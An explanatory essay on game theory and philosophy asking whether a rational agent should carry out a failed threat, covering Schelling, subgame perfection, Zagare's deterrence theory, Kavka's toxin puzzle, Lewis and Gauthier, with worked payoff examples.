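# Should a rational agent carry out punishment that can no longer influence anyone? Failed threats, commitment and acausal bargaining

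## What does it mean to punish someone whom a threat did not influence?

Someone who makes a threat tries to influence another's choice by announcing that they will do some harm if the other acts in a certain way, and hopes never to have to do it. If the other party acts that way anyway, the threatener must decide whether to carry out the punishment, even though it can no longer prevent anything and usually leaves the punisher worse off. Game theorists, military strategists and philosophers have disagreed about that decision for decades.

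In a well-known case, President Barack Obama said in August 2012 that the Syrian government would cross a red line for the United States if it moved or used a large quantity of chemical weapons, and that there would be unspecified "enormous consequences". On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying chemical weapons struck the suburbs of Damascus. In *On the Chemical Atrocities Perpetrated by the Syrian Government*, Secretary of State Kerry (2013) blamed the Syrian government, said at least 1,429 people had died, and argued for a response, partly because other countries were watching to see whether the United States meant what it said. Hillary Clinton said more bluntly, "If you say you're going to strike, you have to strike," a remark that The Nation's *Obama and the Cult of ‘Credibility’* singled out for criticism.

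Obama did not strike Syria. According to the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, whose account Shannon Brandt Ford discussed for the Lowy Institute, he thought that proving you are willing to bomb someone was about the worst reason to use force. Russia then worked with him to remove most of Syria's chemical weapons stockpile, and some people took this as a vindication of his decision. Phil Gordon called it luck in an interview excerpted in Albright Stonebridge Group's *Senior Advisor Phil Gordon offers insights on U.S. policy*, and said he had worried at the time that the next American threat would be empty.

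Much of this dispute was about reputation. Kerry named Iran, Hezbollah and North Korea among those who would draw conclusions, so a strike in 2013 might still have influenced somebody. The harder question is whether a rational agent should punish someone who ignored its threat when punishing would leave the agent worse off and influence nobody.

### Threats, warnings and promises

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the vocabulary for discussing threats in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which includes the essay as a chapter. On his account, someone who makes a threat asserts that he will do, in some contingency, what he would plainly prefer not to do if the contingency arose. This preference separates a threat from a warning. A landowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is only warning him, since she would want to call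 them anyway. If she says that she will shoot him, she is making a threat if she would prefer not to shoot. When a warning fails, there is no puzzle about why she carries it out, because she already has a reason to call the police.

The *threatener* here is the agent who announces a policy of punishing a certain choice, or whom others predict will follow such a policy. The *target* is the agent whose choice the threatener hopes to influence. *Punishment* means an act that harms the target and also leaves whoever carries it out worse off. A *failed threat* is one whose target has done what the threatener wanted to prevent.

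*Deterrence* is preventing an act through the expectation of punishment. *Extortion* is threatening to do something costly to both sides unless the target hands something over. Much of the literature calls this "blackmail", even when no secrets are involved. A deterrer wants the target to leave things as they are, while an extortionist wants the target to act. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that a deterrent threat can stand for years without a time limit, whereas a demand for action needs a deadline, or the target can stall. Once either kind of threat has failed, though, the threatener faces the same decision about whether to carry it out.

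A *promise* is a pledge to benefit someone who acts as one wishes. Like a threat, it announces a response to another's behaviour that leaves the person who carries it out worse off. A threatener has to act only if the threat fails, whereas someone who makes a promise has to act only if it works. The maker of a promise is therefore tempted to default after getting what he wanted, while the threatener is tempted to default after failing to get it, when punishing the target can no longer secure it.

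A threat is *credible* when the target has reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out. By definition, the threatener would prefer not to, so credibility usually requires some form of *commitment*, which is anything that settles in advance how an agent will act, even if it later prefers to act differently. In Schelling's example, a driver speeds up until he cannot stop in time, and the other driver, if he sees this, has to give way. The first driver commits to one action whatever the other does, but a threatener has to commit to one response if the target attacks and another if it refrains.

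### The game in numbers

A small game with invented payoffs shows how these ideas relate. The target first chooses whether to attack. If it attacks, the threatener chooses whether to punish.

| What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| The target refrains | 0 | 0 |
| The target attacks, the threatener does not punish | −10 | 4 |
| The target attacks, the threatener punishes | −13 | −5 |

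An attack costs the threatener 10 and earns the target 4. Punishing costs the threatener a further 3 and takes 9 from the target.

Suppose the target is sure that punishment would follow an attack. Attacking would bring it −5 and refraining 0, so it refrains, and the threatener gets 0 instead of −10. If the target instead thinks the threatener would punish with probability *p*, it can expect 4 − 9*p* from attacking, which is negative once *p* exceeds 4/9. A target that cares only about its average payoff will therefore refrain even if it thinks punishment is slightly less likely than not.

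This leaves out what the target expects if it behaves well. The game theorist Roger Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, measures the deterrent value of a threat as the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one. If the second probability is *q*, and undeserved punishment would also take 9 from the target, then refraining is worth −9*q*, and the target holds back only if *p* − *q* is greater than 4/9. A threatener who is certain to punish in either case deters nobody, because the target loses 9 whatever it does and gains 4 by provoking. Every working threat therefore includes a promise of restraint. This also rules out defending punishment on the ground that harshness in itself makes others careful, because it is the link between their conduct and the response that influences them.

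Once the target has attacked, the threatener's payoff is −10 and the target's is 4. Punishment would lower these to −13 and −5, so the two adversaries now both prefer that it not take place. Schelling wrote that once a threat has failed, "its deterrence value is zero", and only the commitment is left to motivate carrying it out, so both parties have an interest in finding some way to undo that commitment. A target who foresees this by backward induction (reasoning from the last move to the first) has grounds for not believing the threat unless something will hold the threatener to it.

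The same example also shows how promises differ from threats. Suppose the threatener had instead promised the target 5 for refraining. The target would accept, since it prefers 5 to the 4 it could get by attacking. The threatener would end at −5, which is better than −10 but a good deal worse than the 0 it would get from a successful threat. Anything it gives beyond the minimum needed to beat 4 is wasted. By contrast, doubling the threatened punishment would not have lowered the threatener's payoff, as long as the target believed the threat and complied. Schelling even said that no threat is too large to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe. That holds only when the threat is certain to succeed. If it may fail, its size matters a great deal to the agent who would have to carry it out.

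### Four ways in which a threat can fail to influence

In the simplest kind of failure, the target weighs the threat and attacks anyway. Suppose an attack is worth 4 to the target and punishment would take away 9. A target that thinks the threatener is probably bluffing, and puts the probability of punishment *p* at 0.2, expects to gain 2.2 by attacking. It would have refrained if it had been convinced. Another target might fully believe the threat but value the attack at 12, so that it still comes out 3 ahead after being punished. A more credible threat would not have stopped it.

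A threat can also fail because the target never learned of it. Slantchev's example is the doomsday device in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which responds automatically to a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. The commitment could hardly be firmer, but it cannot deter the Americans because the Soviets have not told them that the device exists. Targets sometimes avoid learning of threats on purpose. Schelling observed that a person who makes himself unreachable, or destroys the channel through which a threat would come, may discourage the threatener from making one. But he must do so before the threatener commits to the threat.

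Other targets would act the same whatever anyone told them. Schelling mentions madmen and small children, whom threats often cannot control, and people who have already committed themselves to the act. Threatening someone already committed can only make the harm to both sides certain. An *unresponsive* target like these chooses the same way whether or not the threatener would really punish, while a *responsive* target's choice depends on whether the threatener would. It can be hard to tell which kind one is facing, and a target has every reason to hide the difference. Schelling remarks that someone who seems too obstinate to heed a threat, or unable to understand it, may avoid being threatened.

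Finally, the target may have acted before the threatener existed. A government that comes to power in a revolution might adopt a rule of punishing everyone who informed for the old secret police. The informers made their choice years earlier, before there was anyone to issue the threat, so the rule could not have influenced most of them. But someone who expected a revolution and guessed what sort of government would follow might have refused to inform for fear of punishment. This kind of threat can work only if the target predicts it, because the later government could not have sent a message back to them.

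The threatener has the same payoffs in these cases, −10 or −13. The cases differ in what would have happened if the threatener had been a different kind of agent, or a better known one. Much of the disagreement about punishment is over whether that difference should count.

The same question arises for the target of extortion. Suppose that, to deter extortionists, the target adopts a policy of retaliating against anyone who threatens it, even though retaliating also harms the target. It then meets an extortionist that would make threats regardless, perhaps because it never considers how its victims will respond. Retaliating will not undo the threat, and the policy could never have deterred this extortionist. The victim's own threat has failed, so any reasons for or against carrying out failed threats apply to the victim too.

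### Judging an act and judging a policy

Those who think punishment pointless after the fact usually rely, explicitly or not, on *causal decision theory*, the view that an agent should choose the act whose effects it expects to be best. As Arbital, an online reference work, describes it, the agent imagines the world as it will already be when it acts, changes only the act, and runs events forward from there. The agent ignores anything the act is merely evidence for. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the difference between evidence and cause with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will also come up heads, but does not cause it to.

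An agent that applies the procedure after the attack will hold back. No response can change the attack, and punishing leads to −13, compared with −10 for holding back.

Causal decision theory can give a different answer when applied earlier. Suppose that before the target chooses, the threatener can press a button that makes punishment automatic, and the target is watching. Pressing the button causes the target to refrain, so it is worth 0, while leaving the button alone is worth −10. A causal decision theorist can therefore approve of committing to punish but condemn the punishment itself when it is a free choice after the attack.

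A similar split arises in *Newcomb's problem*. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would also take an open box holding a thousand. The contents are settled by the time the agent chooses, so causal decision theorists take both boxes. As Weirich explains, they can still grant that it would have been rational to develop a disposition to take only the closed box before the prediction, because the predictor would have responded to that disposition. Like the predictor, the target in the deterrence game responds to what it thinks the threatener is disposed to do, and it has already responded by the time the threatener acts on that disposition.

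A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet, such as "punish any attack" or "never punish". Judged before any attack, against a responsive target that can tell which policy it faces, "punish any attack" yields 0 and "never punish" yields −10. Judged after an attack, punishing loses 3 and gains nothing. Nobody disputes either calculation. A causal decision theorist who still has a free choice after the attack goes by the second. Defenders of *updateless decision theory* hold that an agent should follow the policy that is best according to its prior beliefs, even after learning that it is in a situation where doing so leaves it worse off.

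## Why would carrying out a failed threat be a waste?

The case against punishing after the fact rests on three premises:

1. By the time the threatener has to decide whether to punish, the target has made its choice, and nothing can change it.
2. Punishing costs the threatener something and brings no other benefit, such as a reputation, protection or the satisfaction of revenge.
3. A rational act is the one with the best consequences from now on.

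A rational threatener should therefore not carry out a threat that has failed. *How can humans make precommitments?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, opens by applying this to nuclear war: once deterrence has failed, shooting back will only kill more civilians.

Some people draw a further conclusion, that the threat could not have deterred anyone in the first place. That needs another premise:

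4. The target foresees that the threatener will not punish.

Punishing can be a waste even when this last premise is false and the threat works. Suppose the target in the running game does not know the threatener's payoffs and thinks there is an even chance that the threatener would enjoy revenge. That is more than the 4/9 needed to deter the target, so it does not attack. But the threatener was bluffing and would not have punished an attack. So evidence that threats deter people does not show that it is rational to carry them out.

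### Solving the game from the end

Suppose both sides know the payoffs and know that the other is rational. After an attack, the threatener would hold back, since −10 is better than −13. The target can work this out by backward induction, so it attacks and gets 4.

*Nash equilibrium* is a weaker standard that allows another solution. It requires only that no player could do better by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. A strategy covers every situation in which the player might have to act, so the threatener's strategy includes what it would do if attacked, even if no attack comes. The table gives the threatener's payoff first.

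| | Threatener would punish an attack | Threatener would not punish |
|---|---:|---:|
| Target refrains | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Target attacks | −13, −5 | −10, 4 |

The game has two equilibrium outcomes if neither player randomises. In the peaceful one, the target refrains because it expects punishment. Attacking would lower its payoff from 0 to −5. The threatener cannot improve on its own payoff of 0, since planning to punish doesn't lower that payoff unless the target attacks. In the other outcome, the target attacks because it expects no punishment. It would lose 4 by refraining, and the threatener would lose a further 3 by punishing.

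The threatener would much rather be in the peaceful equilibrium. But the test for a Nash equilibrium does not depend on what would happen at points the players never reach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains for a similar game. The test for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is stricter and requires every player's choice to be best at every point of the game, including those never reached. The peaceful equilibrium fails this test because, once an attack has happened, only the threatener's decision remains, and punishing is the worse option. Only the equilibrium with the attack passes.

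The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced this requirement in a 1965 paper on oligopoly. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) named it "subgame perfect" and pointed out that a table like the one above, which leaves out who moves first, cannot show it. Many games have peaceful-looking equilibria of this kind. In *Equilibrium Refinements*, an MIT course lecture, Wolitzky (2024) calls backward induction the simplest way to exclude those that rest on threats nobody would carry out.

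However, subgame perfection does not independently support premise 3. It requires an agent to choose, at each point it reaches, whatever brings the highest payoff from there on. This is premise 3 applied throughout the game, so anyone who rejects the premise has no reason to accept the requirement.

### The premises in hard cases

Suppose a nuclear attack has destroyed a country, and the commander of a surviving submarine can still fire back. If the attacker has missiles left, retaliation might still influence what it does, so suppose it has fired them all. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion objected that holding back would leave the future to the values of someone willing to start a nuclear war. If so, retaliation does bring a benefit, and premise 2 is false in this case. Another contributor supposed that retaliation would end humanity, and it is difficult to think of a benefit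 that would outweigh that.

A defender of retaliation then has to reject premise 3, as did a third contributor, who wrote that causal decision theory is not rational and that an agent whose commitment has failed should carry out the threat without needing any additional reason. This position is consistent but demanding, because it requires retaliation even when that would end humanity, unless one can show that the commitment was a bad one to make.

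Suppose a taxi driver overcharges a tourist by ten euros, and she threatens to spend the afternoon at the police station unless he gives the money back. He drives off. She is flying home in the morning and will never deal with him again, so she has no reputation with him to protect. But a complaint might spare the next passenger, and if she cares about that, it belongs in her payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a player's utility function is supposed to represent everything the player cares about. If she counts all of this and filing the complaint is still a loss, the waste argument implies that she should not file it.

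Many people would still feel some urge to go to the police, but this may be a habit rather than evidence against premise 3. The same encyclopedia entry reports that people in laboratory experiments tend to play a one-off prisoner's dilemma as if it were one round of a longer series, cooperating at first and learning to defect after some rounds. Those experiments were about cooperation rather than punishment, so they are only suggestive here. Still, someone used to dealing with people she will meet again may well feel the urge to punish even when it does her no good.

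The third case is a punishment nobody will see. Suppose the threatener can secretly drain some money from the target's account, at some trouble to itself, and the target will blame a bank error. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion argued that someone who disregards a commitment once will convince himself and others that he will do it again, and will lose the ability to make new ones. A secret punishment could therefore still benefit the threatener by maintaining its discipline. To exclude that benefit too, we have to assume the threatener will never need to make another commitment.

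The threat could have worked despite the secrecy, because a target that expected to lose the money had a reason to comply even if it would never find out where the money went. The expectation of punishment could therefore have been valuable here, even though the punishment benefits nobody.

Premise 2 covers only costs that the threatener can still avoid. In the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) shows how sinking costs early can help a plaintiff who brings a nuisance suit, a meritless lawsuit filed in the hope of a settlement. A plaintiff who has already paid his lawyer has less to lose by going to trial, so the defendant has more reason to take him seriously.

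The rival views part company with the argument at different points:

- Those who punish for the sake of reputation reject premise 2, because future opponents are watching.
- Retributivists also reject premise 2, because they value punishing a wrong for its own sake.
- The philosopher David Gauthier rejects premise 3, because he thinks an act can be rational as part of a plan that it was rational to adopt.
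- Defenders of updateless decision theory reject premise 3 as well, because they judge the policy from the standpoint of their prior beliefs.
- Those who rely on bluff or uncertainty reject only premise 4.
- Those who build automatic punishment devices can accept all four premises, because they leave the threatener no decision to make after the attack.

### An attack that was not supposed to happen

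Another objection comes from within game theory. Backward induction prescribes a response to every possible move, including moves that no rational player would make. If everyone knows that the threatener punishes attacks, and punishment would leave the target worse off, a rational target does not attack. If a target attacks anyway, it is unclear what the threatener may then believe about that target.

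In the running game, the threatener's beliefs about the target make no difference. The target has no further move, so punishing lowers the threatener's payoff by 3 whatever kind of target it faces. Those beliefs matter once the target can move again, as in a game from political scientist Frank Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory*. In Zagare's game, the target may make a demand, the threatener may give way or resist, and if it resists, the target may back down or fight. The payoffs are rankings, from 4 for a player's best outcome to 1 for its worst.

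| What happens | Threatener's ranking | Target's ranking |
|---|---:|---:|
| The target makes no demand | 4 | 3 |
| The threatener gives way to a demand | 2 | 4 |
| The threatener resists, the target backs down | 3 | 2 |
| The threatener resists, the target fights | 1 | 1 |

The target ranks fighting lowest, so it would back down at the last move. The threatener can therefore resist safely. The target foresees this and makes no demand.

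Now suppose the target makes the demand anyway. The threatener planned to resist because it expected a rational target to back down, but a target that reasoned this way would not have made the demand. The target may have made a mistake, or it may want something other than what the threatener supposed. Zagare also solves the game for a target that would rather fight than back down, and against that target the threatener does better to give way. So the threatener's best response depends on why it thinks the target made the demand.

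According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued that players can no longer treat each other's rationality as common knowledge (something everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on) once someone makes a move that this knowledge ruled out. The game theorist Ken Binmore concluded that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies after someone had left the expected path.

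Selten treated such moves as small mistakes. A player who decides on one act has a tiny probability of doing another, as if its hand had trembled. On this account, the target meant to make no demand but made one by mistake. The mistake is not evidence about what the target will do next, so the threatener can still expect it to back down and should resist.

Trembles also remove the peaceful equilibrium from the running game. Suppose the target means to refrain but attacks by accident 1% of the time. A threatener who punishes attacks then has an expected payoff of −0.13, compared with −0.10 for one who never punishes. Planning to punish didn't lower the threatener's payoff when nobody attacked, but it does once there is any chance of an accidental attack, however small.

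This comparison assumes that the target intends to refrain whatever the threatener's policy is. If the target could tell that the threatener never punishes, it would attack on purpose, and the threatener would get −10 instead of −0.13. Selten's calculation is correct if the threatener's policy does not affect the target's intentions. Someone who thinks rational agents should choose policies will reply that the whole purpose of the policy was to affect those intentions.

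Mistakes are also a more convincing explanation for a single odd move than for a series of them. A target that has defied five threats in a row is probably not doing so by mistake. Robert Aumann and others developed another defence of backward induction that doesn't need to explain odd moves. It assumes players know only that everyone will be rational from now on, so they treat each point they reach as the start of a new game and draw no conclusions from how they got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this may be acceptable after one deviation but is less intuitive when deviations are frequent or systematic.

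The kind of mistake players expect also matters. *Backward induction with players who doubt others' faultlessness* examines small errors in reasoning, where a player thinks that others may reach a different conclusion from the same analysis. In a long centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or let the game continue, such doubts overturn the prediction that the players will not cooperate. These difficulties weaken the claim that a target can always foresee what the threatener will do, but they do not help a threatener who moves last and only has to compare −13 with −10.

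### Zagare's charge against classical deterrence theory

Zagare argued against what he calls classical deterrence theory, the work on nuclear strategy that developed after the Second World War, by applying the requirement that threats be rational to carry out. Schelling is his main example of the theorists who approached the subject through individual decision-makers' choices. In Zagare's account, these theorists modelled the relationship between nuclear powers as the game of Chicken. Each side either cooperates or defects, and if both defect, the result is a war that each ranks last.

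Peace is not an equilibrium of that game. When both sides cooperate, each gets its second-best outcome, and either could get its best by defecting while the other cooperates. A side will not defect if it expects the other to respond with war, but responding with war would give the other side its own worst outcome. Zagare concludes that the theory can explain the long peace of the Cold War only by assuming that the same players are rational when being deterred and irrational when deterring.

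The alternative he developed with Marc Kilgour, perfect deterrence theory, requires a rational choice at every decision point. It leaves open whether a state would rather fight than give way, and counts its threat as credible only if it would. Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, says that in a simple model where both sides know all the preferences, deterrence succeeds if the threat is credible and would hurt the target, and fails otherwise. This does not hold in the longer game above, where a threatener that would rather give way than fight can still deter the target, because the threatener expects to resist without having to fight.

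Zagare cites Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's study of international crises as evidence. He thinks their cases suggest that deterrence is unlikely to succeed between states that would rather back down than fight, and likely to succeed between states that would rather fight. Fred Lawson, the critic he was answering, had cited the same study to argue that Chicken produces cooperation more reliably. They disagree partly about whether a compromise counts as successful deterrence, so the study offers Zagare only limited support.

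Zagare accepts the waste argument. He looks for agents who would want to carry out the punishment, rather than trying to show that an agent should carry out one it would rather avoid. By Schelling's definition, an agent who wants to carry out the punishment is giving a warning rather than making a threat. Such an agent need not be cool-headed. Zagare counts players as rational if they do what they think will further their goals, even if those goals are emotional or disastrous. A leader who wants revenge above all can therefore make threats that are perfectly credible in Zagare's sense.

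The charge of inconsistency is strongest against those who thought that possessing nuclear weapons was enough to deter. Schelling said that a threatener needs something to bind it, and a threatener that is bound does not have to make an irrational choice after the attack. But a president who has promised to retaliate and must still decide whether to give the order is not bound in that way.

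## Can it be rational to make a threat and irrational to carry it out?

A president who has promised to retaliate against a nuclear attack, but remains free not to, may face an enemy who can tell whether she is bluffing. To deter the attack, she may have to actually intend to retaliate, even though she knows that retaliating would do no good if the attack came anyway. Several philosophers have asked whether she could rationally form this intention, and whether she should act on it if deterrence failed.

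### The paradox of deterrence

The philosopher David Lewis set out the problem in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). Sometimes the best way to stop someone from doing harm is to form a genuine intention to retaliate if he does it, so forming that intention seems right. If he does the harm anyway, retaliating seems wrong, because it may only add to the harm. So it can apparently be right to form an intention but wrong to fulfil it.

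In the running game, it can be rational to make a threat even if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. Suppose the target can tell whether the threatener really intends to punish. Using invented odds, say the target attacks 5% of the time if the threatener intends to punish, and always attacks if it does not. A threatener that forms the intention and acts on it has an expected payoff of −0.65, compared with −10 for one that never forms it. But if the target does attack, the threatener that formed the intention gets −13 for punishing and −10 for holding back.

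Many deterrent threats do not raise the paradox. A threatener that could bluff successfully, or make its retaliation automatic, would not need to intend to retaliate. If retaliating would protect its reputation, it would have a reason to do so. Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised. Gregory Kavka, who published a version of the paradox in 1978 and reprinted it in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), also expected real cases to be rare, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. But he noted that writers on nuclear strategy often claimed that only a real intention to retaliate would deter.

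### The moral and the rational version

The 1978 paradox was about morality. Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, even though retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians. Philosophers rarely question the principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong, but the principle is false if the nation is right to form this intention. In ordinary cases the principle seems obvious. A man who means to kill his neighbour at the next insult is about as bad as a murderer, even if the neighbour never insults him again. Kavka thought deterrent intentions were different because they influence what other people do, whether or not anyone ever acts on them. The agent forms one to prevent the situation in which it would have to act.

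In the version about rationality, an intention serves the agent's own ends, whatever they are, but acting on it would not. A leader who wants revenge and cares nothing for foreign civilians might have no reason of this kind to hold back after an attack, although killing them would still be wrong. Kavka removed this difference by stipulating that the threatener does not want revenge for its own sake and knows that the reasons against retaliating will outweigh the reasons for it. He then stated the rational version as three claims that cannot all be true:

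1. Retaliating after the attack would be irrational, because it would do harm without bringing enough benefit to make up for it.
2. Forming the intention to retaliate is rational, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
3. If it would be irrational to do something in certain circumstances, it is irrational to form the intention to do it in those circumstances.

Lewis and Kavka held that the intention to retaliate is rational but the retaliation is irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. In 1984 he concluded that retaliating would therefore be rational too. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he instead concluded that a rational agent usually cannot sincerely intend to retaliate.

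### The toxin puzzle

A puzzle that Kavka published in 1983 helps explain why anyone would insist on the link. As Gauthier retells it, a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes then that you intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but have no lasting effects. The scholar is very good at reading people's intentions, so you have little hope of fooling him. The money doesn't depend on whether you actually drink the toxin.

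You would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars, so you have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. But you also know that in the morning you will have no reason to drink it. If you expect to be rational then, you expect not to drink it, and it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do something you expect not to do. Telling yourself that you will drink it isn't enough. A threatener who knows that punishing will be pointless has the same difficulty intending to punish.

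Kavka concluded that a fully rational and morally good agent cannot form the deterrent intention, even where forming it would be right. Such an agent would have to change itself first, for instance through a re-education programme that left it caring more about retribution than about innocent people. He called this self-corruption and thought it could sometimes be a duty.

Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. Suppose you could have yourself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that would release the toxin at eight. If this were the only way to convince the scholar, you would put up with the uncomfortable night for a million dollars. Deciding to drink gets you the same money without the discomfort, so it must be at least as rational. That seems right if you can do it. But it does not show that drinking would be rational in the morning, when you are not tied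 down and the money is already in the bank.

### Are the intention and the act separate questions?

Gauthier's *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) argues that an act is rational if it was rational to form the intention to do it. MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) reconstructs the argument as follows. Forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it best serves the agent's aims. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must also be rational, even though holding back would by then serve the agent's aims better. On this view, the threatener in the running game should accept −13 after an attack because it is following the intention that gave it the best prospects beforehand.

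MacIntosh notes that this sounds like concluding that something is true because it would be useful if it were. He also suggests that Gauthier could reply that usefulness may be relevant to what is rational, even though it is not relevant to what is true. If rationality is about serving one's aims, the fact that a standard lets an agent deter attacks is some reason to accept it.

Lewis agreed with Gauthier that forming the intention to retaliate was rational and disagreed only about whether retaliating was. Gauthier had said that someone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis answered, "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He could therefore approve of the first and condemn the second without contradicting himself. He accepted the unhappy consequence that an act the agent should perform might cause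 one that it should not. Similarly, he thought that each person who stands ready to launch the missiles "does right and would do wrong", and he saw no need for a single verdict on the whole person.

The toxin puzzle doesn't refute Lewis. At most it shows that you cannot intend to do something while believing that doing it would be irrational. Someone who wrongly believed that drinking the toxin was rational could form the intention and collect the money, but that wouldn't make drinking it any more rational.

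### Making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit held in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. If an agent would be better off believing that it should carry out failed threats, it has a reason to acquire that belief, even if the belief is false. Gauthier answers an objector who reasons this way and suggests that the objector might be Parfit.

An example in Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996) shows why the idea is attractive. Smith knows that if a certain event happened, she would become psychotic, with disastrous results for whoever had caused it. Her enemies know this too, so they leave her alone. She could have treatment but refuses it, and Kroon thinks this is perfectly rational because her condition protects her. But it would be odd to conclude that whatever she did while psychotic would also be rational.

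Gauthier concedes that the objector's position is consistent, but he objects that it makes rationality self-defeating, because an agent who wants its life to go well would have to stop reasoning correctly. He thinks the position rests on a mistaken comparison with belief. A false belief is still false when holding it is useful, because truth does not depend on usefulness. Gauthier denies that acts have an independent standard of this kind. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting both the acts it leads to and those it makes possible, such as a sincere promise.

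Parfit's side can answer that the agent's circumstances are to blame. If a rich eccentric pays people to be irrational, rational people will miss out on the money, but this doesn't show that they misunderstood what rationality requires. Gauthier rejects that answer because he thinks being rational should not limit what an agent can achieve in the way that weak muscles or a bad memory might. A rational agent can still perform the act its reasons count against, so if following those reasons serves its own aims badly, he concludes that it has misidentified its reasons.

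### Why promises pass and single threats fail

Gauthier's 1994 argument starts with a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better by harvesting together than alone. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, I have no reputation here to protect, and I don't particularly care about you. Once you have helped me, helping you would take work and bring me no benefit. If I then consider only the future consequences of my choice, I will not help you. You can foresee this, so we both harvest alone.

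Gauthier thinks I should promise to help and then keep the promise. He calls the promise an "assurance", to avoid the moral associations of promising. I would do better by making a sincere promise and then breaking it, but I cannot choose that as a plan, because a promise I plan to break is not sincere. Promising and then helping is the best plan I can choose.

This does not oblige an agent to stick to every plan it has made. Gauthier's test is whether the agent can expect to do better by keeping a commitment than if it had never made one. If so, it should consider only acts compatible with that commitment. The running game, which includes both a threat and the promise to pay the target 5 for refraining, illustrates the test. Without either commitment, the target would attack and the threatener would get −10.

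| Commitment | If never made | If kept | If broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A promise of 5, after the target has refrained | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| A threat to punish, after the target has attacked | −10 | −13 | −10 |

The threatener loses 5 by keeping its promise but is still better off than if it had promised nothing, so the promise passes the test. The threat fails because, although the threatener loses only 3 by punishing, it ends up worse off than if it had made no threat. Drinking the toxin also passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

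In Gauthier's own example of a threat, our two farms share a lane to the public road, and yours lies beyond mine. You decide to stop helping to maintain the shared part, since I will need to maintain it for my own use anyway. I threaten to let it fall into disrepair if you stop. If the threat works, I get my best outcome. If you ignore it, I can either maintain the lane alone or leave us both without a usable one, and I would rather maintain it. Carrying out the threat would leave me worse off than if I had said nothing.

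Nearly all single threats fail in this way. By definition, carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off than accepting the act it was meant to prevent, so one who has to carry it out would have done better never to make it. A rational agent cannot sincerely intend what it expects to have no reason to do, so it could not sincerely make such a threat. Gauthier admitted that this was somewhat embarrassing, because he had defended nuclear deterrence more than once.

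### Does failure show that the threat was a mistake?

His test has an awkward result for promises as well. In another version of the harvest, cooperating has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to me and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. A promise to cooperate has an expected value of 6.4, so it looks worth making. But if I am unlucky, keeping the promise leaves me with 0, which is worse than if I had never made it, so under the test I should break it.

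I could promise to help my neighbour only if I turn out to be lucky, but he would turn that offer down. He gets 9 by harvesting alone. If he helps me, he gets 10 when I help him in return and nothing when I don't, so my conditional promise is worth only 8 to him. I need an unconditional promise to secure his help, and I cannot sincerely give one if I know I would break it when unlucky.

One solution is to ask only whether the commitment was a good idea when I made it, given what I knew then. If it was, I keep it, even if I have been unlucky. Gauthier once defended this view. It also supports carrying out failed threats, so a threatener that rightly expected −0.65 from its threat should punish in the 5% of cases where the target attacks.

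He gave this up because he came to think that a threatener learns something new when the threat fails. When I made the threat, I believed it was the best thing I could do. Now that you have defied it, I know I would have done better without it. If I carry it out anyway, I ignore this knowledge and do something I know makes my life go worse. I learn nothing like this when a promise has worked, because you have helped me as I hoped.

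The threat's failure does not show that making it was a bad decision. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire would have been richer without it, but buying it was not a mistake. Gauthier allows for this, since he imagines a threatener that judged the odds correctly and even expected the threat to fail. He holds that the agent should consider what it now knows when deciding whether to carry out the threat. That view is reasonable, but Lewis could say the same, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks an agent should go by its earlier odds. Defenders of updateless decision theory, for example, will not let news of the failure change the plan.

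### A policy of threatening

Gauthier accepted that punishment can be rational as part of a general policy of making threats and carrying them out, as when a firm always retaliates against competitors who cut their prices. Retaliating in a particular case may lose the firm money, even after counting the effect on its reputation. But the firm should compare how it does with the policy, including this loss, to how it would have done without it, and the policy may have deterred many other price cuts.

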